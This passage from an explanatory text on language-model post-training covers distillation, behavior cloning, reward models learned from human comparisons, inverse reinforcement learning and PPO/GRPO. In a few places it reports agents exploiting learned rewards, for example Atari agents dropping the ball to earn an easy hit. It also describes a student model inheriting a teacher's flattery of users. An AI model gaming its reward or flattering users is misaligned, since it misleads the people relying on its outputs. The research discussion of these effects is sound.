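| Student | Probability of A | Probability of B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Spread out | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Forward KL weights each answer by how often the teacher gives it, so it heavily penalizes the cautious student for almost never giving B. Reverse KL uses the student's frequencies instead, so it penalizes the other student for giving B four times as often as the teacher. The cautious student is better if B is a mistake, but has lost some variety if B is an equally good way to phrase the answer.

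Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters most when the student is too small to match it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task. Reverse KL worked much better than forward KL for training on general instructions, while forward KL did well in arithmetic. In summarization, moving toward reverse KL made the outputs less varied but often better.

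On-policy distillation, in the form common in 2025 and 2026, usually uses reverse KL and can estimate it from the tokens the student happens to write. Each token receives the score

$$\ln \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is about −3.9, and training makes that token less likely. This works like reinforcement learning with a reward at every token instead of one at the end. The KL penalty in RLHF uses the same comparison, with the starting model in the teacher's place. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published a recipe for this method in October 2025. By April 2026 there was enough work to survey, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites versions for agents and for models that process images.

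### Whether cloning really suffers in long tasks

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that long tasks need on-policy training less than researchers had thought. They do not dispute cloning's quadratic worst-case bound, which seems to make such training necessary, but they show that a model trained with the usual logarithmic loss needs fewer demonstrations than the bound implies.

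The argument is simplest for an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation. Until the copy first disagrees with the expert, both policies produce the same run, so the probability that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them is in control. A run that contains a disagreement can lose at most *R*, the largest total reward available, however many more mistakes the copy then makes in situations the expert would not have reached.

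The logarithmic loss matters because it scores the probability of the whole trajectory. With *n* demonstrations, it keeps the chance of any disagreement to roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the learner can choose from. A loss that only counts wrong actions keeps the error rate per step to about that level, which leaves room for a chance of disagreement up to *T* times as large. Measuring *J* as reward instead of cost, Foster and colleagues obtain

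$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{copy}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length *T* does not appear. Their result rests on several assumptions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- The same network must handle every step, so that the number of possible policies does not grow with the length of the task.
- The total reward must stay bounded. If every step can earn a point, *R* grows with *T*, and the bound grows in proportion to *T*, as DAgger's does when recovery is easy.
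- The expert must be deterministic. With an expert that acts partly at random, the error shrinks only with the square root of *n*, though it still does not depend on length if *R* is fixed.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on cloning across all sets of policies that meet these conditions, but they expect interaction to help with particular problems. They construct an example in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but a simple second move corrects any mistake. A cloned policy has to get the first move right, while one trained with DAgger can learn the correction instead.

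In experiments by Foster and colleagues, longer episodes did not significantly harm copies of a simulated walker or of an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider. But in their language task, which was to close a string of open brackets in the right order, the copy did worse as the strings got longer. They attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer strings. That explanation is consistent with their theory, but it means length can still matter when longer tasks are harder.

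Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer an explanation for why on-policy methods often win in practice anyway: the teacher makes mistakes. They model it as a good policy $\pi^*$ mixed with noise ν:

$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$$

At each step, the teacher follows the noise with probability η and otherwise follows a good policy. The student sees only this teacher, but its goal is to do as well as the good policy.

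If each step is noisy with independent probability η, a demonstration of *T* steps is free of noise with probability $(1-\eta)^T$. At 1% noise, about 37% of demonstrations with 100 steps are free of noise, but only about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 steps. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, once η exceeds roughly 1/*T*, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. The same is true of any other method that learns only from recordings, even if it is given an exact description of the noise.

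On-policy training avoids the problem because the student acts and the teacher only labels its actions, so a bad label is not carried out and does not push the rest of the run off course. If the learner knows the noise in the labels, the number of rounds it needs grows at most with the square of the length of the run. If it doesn't, the number need not depend on length, as long as the good policy is deterministic and the noise is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one wrong action.

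They tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher corrupted 20% of the time, and on school mathematics problems, where they made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature, which controls how random its choices are, from 1 to 4. On-policy training clearly beat cloning with the noisy teachers and roughly matched it with the clean ones. A temperature of 4 is far higher than normal use requires, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how much it matters in practice.

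The two results are compatible because Foster and colleagues want the student to match the teacher as it is, while Sriraman and colleagues want it to match a better version of the teacher. Some of the shared assumptions fit language models well, since a transformer uses the same weights at every token and a mathematics answer or a code repair usually receives a single score.

The noise model reasonably describes a teacher that samples its tokens and occasionally makes a mistake in a long calculation, but not one with a consistent misconception. Both papers' main theorems also assume that the student can represent the policy it is trying to match. This assumption is plausible when student and teacher have the same design and size, but not when a small model learns from a much larger one.

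### A test on coding agents

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 student models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to repair real software, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model as the teacher. At each turn, the teacher acted with some probability, which fell toward zero over training, and otherwise the student acted. Whichever model acted, the teacher also generated its own response, and the student learned to predict it.

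This method works with commercial models that do not reveal their token probabilities, because the student needs only the teacher's text. It also helps weak students get started. In ordinary on-policy distillation, a weak student's attempt may fail early, and the computation used to score the rest of it is wasted. After about 3,000 training samples, the DAgger-style 4B student solved 20 of 100 test problems, compared with 13 for on-policy distillation.

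Li and colleagues tested the finished agents on 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests for the repairs:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
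| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing of turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger-style method solved about 18 more problems than on-policy distillation with the smaller student and about 17 more with the larger. On 100 problems held out from the training collection, it solved one more with the smaller student and three more with the larger. Differences of this size could partly be luck, although the order is the same for both students. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker still, because that method trained on 293 problems, while the others drew on a collection of 2,338.

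Li and colleagues also measured the distribution shift directly. They let the 4B students act alone and calculated the reverse KL from the teacher in the situations the students reached. With fine-tuning on the teacher's runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with the mixed runs it stayed near 0.10. A developer can use the same check to notice when a student is drifting from its teacher in use, even while its loss on recorded examples looks good.

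The paper's analysis of failures is less informative than its percentages suggest. The paper reports that 44.3% of the on-policy student's failures to submit a repair involved repetitive loops, but the student failed to submit only about seven times.

### What the student inherits

On-policy distillation corrects the student where it departs from its teacher, but its loss does not measure whether the teacher is right. A student that learns perfectly will therefore reproduce the teacher's factual errors and undesirable behaviors along with its skills. Reverse KL can suppress the teacher's rare answers, but it reinforces its most frequent ones, whether or not they are true.

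The analysis by Sriraman and colleagues helps to show which of a teacher's faults a student can avoid learning. In their result for unknown noise, η(1 + ρ) must stay below 1, where η is the teacher's error rate and ρ is the largest share of the noise that falls on any one action. If the mistakes are scattered over many actions, ρ is small and the student can tolerate a lot of noise. If they all take the same form, ρ is 1 and the teacher must be right more than half the time. A student can therefore learn to ignore occasional arithmetic mistakes, but if its teacher flatters users in most of its answers, the student has no way to tell that the flattery is a fault.

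Training on the student's own output does not by itself solve John Schulman's problem of teaching a model to say "I don't know" when it hasn't learned the answer. If the student makes up a birthday and the teacher has learned the real one, training pushes the student toward the correct date. The teacher would have to give "I don't know" a high probability based on what the student has learned, and ordinary distillation doesn't train it to do that.

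The training prompts may also fail to cover refusals. The student trains on its own outputs, but only on those that follow from the prompts. If every prompt asks for a code repair, the loss doesn't directly measure whether the student still refuses to help make a weapon. Li and colleagues tested coding ability, so their experiments give no direct evidence on whether this training preserves refusals better than plain fine-tuning does.

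For instruction training, Agarwal and colleagues report gains of two percentage points on one set of difficult reasoning tasks and one point on a set of exam questions. These tests measure whether the model can answer questions correctly, not whether it follows a user's instructions or respects limits on them.

They also tested one form of honesty, whether a summary contains only what the article supports. Because even large models make unsupported claims, they expected distillation alone to fall short and added a reward from another model, which judged whether the article implied the summary. Trained with both, the student wrote more faithful summaries than its teacher, which was twelve times its size. When they gave more weight to copying the teacher, the summaries came closer to the human-written references, but their faithfulness improved less.

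## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Behavior cloning and DAgger depend on an expert who can do the task, but people can often recognize good behavior that they cannot produce. For example, a person would struggle to control the joints of a simulated one-legged robot well enough to demonstrate a backflip, but could watch two attempts and say which came closer. A reward model learns from such comparisons how to score behavior.

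Developers need the reward model because people cannot judge everything an agent does. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million steps, which would take more than 900 hours to watch. The 5,500 human comparisons covered at most 0.55% of those steps.

### Three processes at once

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
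2. A program takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's trajectories. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the answers collected so far, leaving out the "can't tell" answers.

The agent keeps training while people compare clips of its behavior. The first clips come from a policy with random weights, and people make comparisons less often as training goes on. The comparisons have to continue throughout training, because an improving policy reaches situations that no earlier clip showed and may exploit the reward model's errors there.

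Christiano and colleagues removed other clues to the goal. The standard robot tasks end an attempt when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the task even if it never sees a reward. The researchers took out these early endings and blacked out the score on the Atari screen, so the agents had only the comparisons to guide them.

### Turning choices into a reward

The reward model gives a number to every step of a clip. If *R*(A) is the sum of these numbers over clip A, the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

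$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose the sums are 1.2 for clip A and 0.2 for clip B. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%. Sums of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win in the same way.

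*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a psychological interpretation of the formula. Suppose a person perceives the value of each clip with some random error and picks the one that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Such a person is nearly always right when one clip is much better and close to guessing when the two clips are about equal.

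Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the predictions and the answers:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B and ½ for a tie, and $\mu_B$ is $1 - \mu_A$. In the example, the effect of one answer depends on how well the model predicted it. The table assumes that a training step changes each sum directly, by half the slope of the loss:

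| Person's answer | Loss before the step | New sums for A and B | New chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.31 | 1.33 and 0.07 | 78% |
| Tie | 0.81 | 1.08 and 0.32 | 68% |
| B is better | 1.31 | 0.83 and 0.57 | 57% |

An answer that contradicts the prediction moves the sums almost three times as far as one that confirms it. In a real network, the step changes weights that also affect the scores of other clips, so a few thousand answers can produce a reward for millions of situations.

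People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

The correction only changes the example's 73% to 71%, but it matters more when the gap is large. If clip A leads by 10 and the person chooses B, the loss is 10 under the plain formula but only about 3 with the correction. The slope of the loss also falls almost to zero, so one accidental choice hardly changes the model.

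The researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their outputs after putting them on the same scale. They had to set the scale because comparisons do not fully determine it and reinforcement learning can be very sensitive to the size of the reward. For example, when clips are of equal length, adding the same number to the reward at every step leaves every prediction unchanged.

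More seriously, the formula treats disagreement between people as error around a single shared opinion. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, the same gap the model would learn if everyone slightly preferred A. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review methods that fit several reward functions or adapt the reward to each user. They also question whether the Bradley-Terry model is needed when the only aim is to rank responses. In Sun's earlier work, a simple classifier that labeled chosen responses good and rejected ones bad could also rank them, and often did so better than Bradley-Terry when people's answers were noisy.

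### What the agents learned

The researchers first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. They also ran it with a simulated judge, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

In eight simulated robot tasks, including hopping, swimming and balancing a pendulum, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as a simulated judge's to equally useful. People did better than the simulated judge on a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because they were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but this helped the agent less.

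The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agents learned a good deal in most games, and human answers usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the game's own score. People rewarded any progress toward passing another car, whereas an agent learning from the score had to discover by chance how to pass one. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the color of its blocks, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that clips of one or two seconds may have been too confusing to judge.

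They then taught behaviors that had no existing reward function. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the one-legged robot could do a backflip, land upright and do another. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a car learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other traffic for much of the race, though changes in the background disrupted this.

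These results made the method look affordable. Training an Atari agent took about a day and cost about $25 in computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 of labor at the US minimum wage. At the 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues later assumed, the labor would cost about $48. Either way, labor and computing cost similar amounts, so asking for fewer comparisons could no longer save much.

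The experiments are less convincing as a test of whether lay people can convey a goal that nobody can write down. In the tasks with a known reward, contractors did most of the judging, but they followed written rules. For the hopping robot, for example, they had to judge first by how far its center moved to the right and use its height to break ties. The backflip had no known reward, but the researchers judged those clips themselves. They also ran each task only once with human judges, but averaged the results from simulated feedback over three or five runs.

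### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons can only reward behavior that the agent has already tried. In a game where random play never achieves anything, every clip looks equally bad, so the judge's comparisons contain almost no information. To address this, Ibarz and colleagues first trained the policy to copy demonstrations. They then showed the judge clips of that policy playing, fitted a reward model to the judge's answers, and continued with reinforcement learning and further comparisons.

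In some runs they also generated comparisons automatically, by pairing clips from the imitation policy with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better. They tested the method on nine Atari games, requesting up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly from a simulated judge.

By the paper's headline count, the combined method did better than copying alone in seven of the nine games. It outperformed the human demonstrator in two, Pong and Enduro. The demonstrator was weak at both games, so "superhuman" is a low bar here. Average scores for seven games, all with a simulated judge, show how much the demonstrations mattered:

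| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and the game's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |

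Demonstrations were essential in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Hero, another game that requires long exploration, extra comparisons did not help unless the agent also had demonstrations. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Across the games, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

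In the game Private Eye, however, learning from comparisons made the agent perform much worse than copying alone, except when the researchers added the automatic comparisons that favored the demonstrations.

Human judges caused a different problem when they tried to guide the agent. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome they could see, but they favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a useless behavior because the reward model scored it highly.

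In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than scoring points, so the agent sometimes did better by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

Such guidance had helped in 2017 with the Ant robot and in Enduro. The difference is probably whether the agent can collect the intermediate reward without making progress. In Enduro, an agent can hardly overtake cars without doing well in the race, but in Montezuma's Revenge it can avoid dying by standing still. The judges also mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which made little difference in most games but hurt the agent badly in Montezuma's Revenge.

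Ibarz and colleagues checked the reward model by plotting its scores against the game's. In Q*bert, the model trained on human answers missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had colored one block or two, but agreed well with the true score over 1,000 steps. A reward model's accuracy on individual choices can therefore be misleading. In Enduro, the loss of the model trained on simulated answers stayed at more than four times the lowest achievable value because many clips differed by only a point. The model had still learned that crashes were bad, and the agent played well.

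### What to ask, and whom

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people could compare clips much more consistently than score them. They did not report an experiment on this with people, but they tested scores using a simulated judge, which supplied the exact total reward of each clip for the reward model to predict. In the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from these scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. In Atari, where they reduced each reward to roughly its sign, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

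A comparison gives little information about how much better one clip is. A judge who never makes a mistake gives the same answer for rewards of 10 and 11 as for rewards of 10 and 100. The model can learn the difference only from other comparisons that involve rewards in between. In Seaquest, the agent's submarine has to collect divers and bring them to the surface. Comparisons did not show how much more this is worth than shooting enemies, and the agent never learned to surface. The extra time it gained for shooting also outweighed the small penalty for running out of air.

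Longer clips give the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. With robots, a reward model trained on single frames did much worse than one trained on the same number of clips. Judges needed a moment to understand even a very short clip. For longer clips, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. That choice seems reasonable for a running robot, whose progress is visible at every moment, but the results on Qbert suggest that a game may need longer clips.

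There is weaker evidence that selecting which pairs people compare helps. Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people the ones on which their three reward models disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit and went back to random selection, which also let them use a single reward model.

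More recent methods for language models choose pairs by how much the answer should improve the model. Sun and van der Schaar describe a version for a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the response. If *d* is the difference between the two responses' features, written as a column of numbers, and *p* is the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response, the pair contributes

$$p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\mathsf T}$$

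to a matrix called the Fisher information, and the method chooses the pairs that make its determinant largest. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so it is wasteful to ask about obvious cases. But two nearly identical responses are also a poor choice, because *d* is close to zero. The most useful questions compare responses that differ a great deal but seem about equally good. Selecting by uncertainty alone ignores the size of *d*, though this may not explain why it failed to help in Atari.

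Neither Atari paper compares expert and lay judges on the same task. The 2017 robot results suggest that a contractor with clear instructions can be nearly as useful as a perfect judge. The 2018 results suggest that instructions do not fully control what people reward. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that contractors working on the same run applied different standards, and that answers arrived in bursts, which concentrated too many comparisons in one stage of training. For the Atari games, they asked contractors to play for five minutes before judging, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. This problem is harder with text, because a judge may need to know the subject.

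### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from demonstrations, so it needs no comparisons. More than one reward usually fits the demonstrations, but an inferred reward can still be useful because it lets the policy learn from its own outputs while the expert supplies only a fixed set of demonstrations.

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, is an influential method of this kind. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behavior from the policy's. The policy then learns by reinforcement learning to behave in ways that the discriminator takes for the expert's, and the two networks continue to train in turn. For a language model, Sun and van der Schaar give the discriminator's objective as

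$$\max_D\ \left\{\text{average over demonstrations of } \ln D(x,y) + \text{average over the policy's responses of } \ln\big(1 - D(x,y)\big)\right\}$$

where *D* is the estimated probability that response *y* to prompt *x* is a demonstration. They then use the reward $\ln D - \ln(1 - D)$. If the discriminator is as good as possible and sees equal numbers of each, this reward equals

$$\ln \pi_E(y \mid x) - \ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

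with $\pi_E$ the demonstrator and π the policy. On-policy distillation calculates the same quantity from a teacher's token probabilities. The discriminator estimates it when there are only recordings and no teacher to query.

For example, suppose the demonstrator gives a certain response 30% of the time and the policy gives it 10% of the time. The best discriminator assigns a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, that the response came from the demonstrator, and the reward is ln 3, about 1.1. As the policy gives the response more often, the reward falls, reaching zero at 30%. This is why the method corrects a policy in the situations the policy itself reaches, but gives it no reason to outperform the demonstrator. A reward learned from comparisons has no such built-in limit, because a judge can prefer something that no demonstrator ever did.

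*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, applied inverse reinforcement learning to the data that developers normally use for supervised fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues describe a version that works from the fixed demonstrations alone, without generating new responses. They report that it performs the task well while keeping the model's outputs varied, and that it produces a reward function as well as a policy. Wulfmeier co-wrote their summary, so it is not an independent assessment.

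A discriminator can also succeed at telling demonstrations from the model's responses without measuring quality. If the demonstrations are longer or have more headings, it may reward length or headings instead. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) addresses this with a method called PARED, which gives the discriminator only eight features of a response, including its length, its mix of topics, and helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model. The discriminator is simple enough for a developer to see how each feature affects the reward, and PARED refits it as the policy changes.

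Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 answers suited to either adults or children. The student was a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters that already followed instructions. A Gemini model compared each trained version with the original student, and the win rates leave out ties:

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
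| PARED without fine-tuning | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

The improvement from 79.0% to 85.8% supports the claim that demonstrations contain information that fine-tuning does not extract. It came from new responses to the same prompts, without further training on the demonstrations. The learned combination of features also did better than maximizing the two scores.

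PARED's advantage only partly carried over to the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. It raised the win rate from 50.1% after fine-tuning to 61.8%, but reinforcement learning on the two scores alone reached 75.9%. When Wiliński and colleagues left length out of the features, PARED without fine-tuning reached 84.6% on Qwen instead of 72.1%.

Recognizing a demonstration is also easier than choosing between two responses from the same model. In a separate test, the discriminator ranked a demonstration above a model's response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when the discriminator picked the best of 16 responses from that model, the Gemini judge preferred that pick to a random alternative only 58.2% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 responses may have been too similar for selection to help much. They also acknowledge that they used only one AI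 judge, so part of the measured gain from training could reflect its preference for a certain style or length.

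## Optimizing against the reward while staying near the starting model

Once a reward model can score any response, reinforcement learning can adjust the policy to get higher scores. A single large update can ruin the policy, because the data for it came from the policy's previous version, so PPO uses clipping to limit the size of each update. Many small updates can also do harm by leading the policy to produce responses unlike any that people compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. To limit this, a KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model.

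### The policy gradient

The quantity to raise is the expected reward, the sum over all trajectories of their probability times their total reward *R*:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

Training needs the slope of *J* with respect to the weights θ, written ∇*J*. Nobody can list every trajectory, and a game like Pong gives the program no formula to differentiate. An identity from calculus gets around both problems. The slope of a logarithm is ∇ln *P* = ∇*P*/*P*, so ∇*P* = *P* ∇ln *P*, and therefore

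$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\, \nabla P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \ln P_\theta(\tau)$$

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories that the policy itself produces, so a program can estimate it by running the policy. The logarithm turns the trajectory's probability into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on θ, so what remains is

$$\nabla J = \text{average of } R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

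Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It makes every action in a trajectory more probable in proportion to the trajectory's total reward.

A network playing Pong can output a number *z* and move the racket up with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The slope of ln *p* with respect to *z* is 1 − *p*, and the slope of ln(1 − *p*) is −*p*. Each update changes *z* by the step size times the slope for the move taken, multiplied by +1 if the agent wins the rally and −1 if it loses. If *p* is 0.6, an upward move in a winning rally raises *z* by 0.4 times the step size, and a downward move in a losing rally raises it by 0.6 times the step size. Good and bad strokes in a winning rally get the same credit, so telling them apart requires averaging over many rallies.

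This noise is worse when all rewards have the same sign. If every response scores between 9 and 10, every response the policy samples becomes more probable, and the better ones stand out only slightly. Subtracting a baseline *b*(*s*) from the reward helps without changing the average, because

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

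The usual baseline is the value *V*(*s*), the reward the policy can expect from situation *s* onward. The amount by which an action does better than this is its advantage, *A*. A second network, the value network or critic, learns to estimate *V*. A common estimate of the advantage combines its predictions with the rewards that actually arrived:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

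At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the next reward and the critic's prediction of everything after it. At λ = 1 it uses all the later rewards, which makes it noisier but avoids the critic's errors about later situations.

### Limiting each update

The policy gradient shows which direction to update the policy in, but not how large a step is safe. As in behavior cloning, the problem is distribution shift, in this case between two versions of the same policy.

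Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how much damage the shift can do. Let *L* be the reward the new policy would earn if it met each situation as often as the old policy did. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

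where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute size. An update that maximizes the right-hand side can never make the policy worse.

The penalty in this guarantee is too large to use directly. With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, *C* is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.0001 lowers the guaranteed reward by about 4. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a constraint. Their algorithm, TRPO, maximizes *L* while keeping the average KL divergence below a fixed limit, which defines the "trust region". The strict guarantee no longer holds, but in their robot and Atari experiments the policy still tended to improve steadily with little tuning.

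Researchers still use the bound. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies it to language models trained on verifiable rewards, treating the whole response as one action. The paper notes that the guarantee holds for the KL divergence in either direction.

TRPO is complicated to implement, and it does not work with networks in which the policy and the critic share weights. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, got a similar effect by changing the objective. Write $\rho_t$ for the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. PPO maximizes

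$$\text{average of } \min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is typically 0.2. For a good action with an advantage of 1, raising the ratio from 1.1 to 1.2 raises the objective from 1.1 to 1.2. Raising the ratio from 1.2 to 1.3 earns nothing more, so the slope is zero and this action stops pushing the weights.

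For a bad action with an advantage of −1, lowering the ratio below 0.8 does not increase the objective any further. If earlier steps have wrongly raised its ratio to 1.3, the minimum is the unclipped value of −1.3, so training can still correct the mistake. Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio past the limit, but updates for other actions can still push it past, since all actions share the same weights.

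Because of the clipping, PPO can make several passes over each batch of trajectories. Schulman and colleagues tested different limits on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result in each task gets 1:

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping at 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping at 0.3 | 0.70 |
| KL penalty that adapts to a target (best setting) | 0.74 |
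| Fixed KL penalty (best setting) | 0.72 |

Without a limit, training repeatedly on the same data left the agents worse than random on average, mainly because of a very poor result in one task. The penalties in this table measure distance from the policy before the update, as TRPO does. PPO had the highest average reward over the entire training period in 30 of 49 Atari games, compared with 18 for ACER, a more complicated algorithm. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER was highest in 28 games and PPO in 19, so PPO learned quickly but did not usually finish highest.

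### Replacing the critic with a group of answers

Training a language model with PPO takes four networks, as Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in its work on mathematics, does without the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and judges each one against the rest:

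$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If a model samples eight answers to a mathematics problem, and two are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO applies PPO's clipped objective with the same advantage for every token in an answer, so it cannot give more credit to the decisive line of a proof. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

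Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65; if four are correct, each of them gets 1. Zeng and colleagues describe an alternative, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses without dividing, giving an unbiased estimate of the advantage. They also report an argument that plain REINFORCE may be enough because fine-tuning a language model produces less noisy gradients than the tasks PPO was designed for. Developers use both PPO and REINFORCE.

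### A price for leaving the starting model

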